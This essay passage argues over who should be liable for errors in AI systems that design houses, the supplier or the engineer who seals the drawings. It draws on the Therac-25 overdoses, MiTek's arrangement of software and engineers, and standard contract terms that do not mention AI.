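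Making the supplier liable would do the most to reduce errors in the AI system itself. The supplier can test its system on thousands of houses and correct a flaw for every customer, while an engineer can only look for flaws one house at a time. Truss plate companies already come close to this arrangement. MiTek, for example, both writes the software and employs the engineers who seal the designs. A supplier that shared the losses might also stop selling to engineers who never open its drawings.

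Suppliers do sometimes take the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Elish notes that the machine's operators could learn of a malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had assigned fault to the manufacturer. An engineer who had kept her prompts and the AI system's output could more easily show that the supplier's error caused a failure.

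Contracts may still leave the engineer to pay. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed "software ownership without liability" among the barriers to accountability in computing. The standard contracts that many American architects and builders use do not mention AI, according to a lawyer's analysis cited in *EO insurance AI exclusion design firms*, from the anonymous website AI Home Building. A legislature could make suppliers liable despite their contract terms, but it should leave the engineer responsible for the site facts and design criteria she supplied. If the supplier also had to pay for her mistakes in these, she would have less reason to visit the site.
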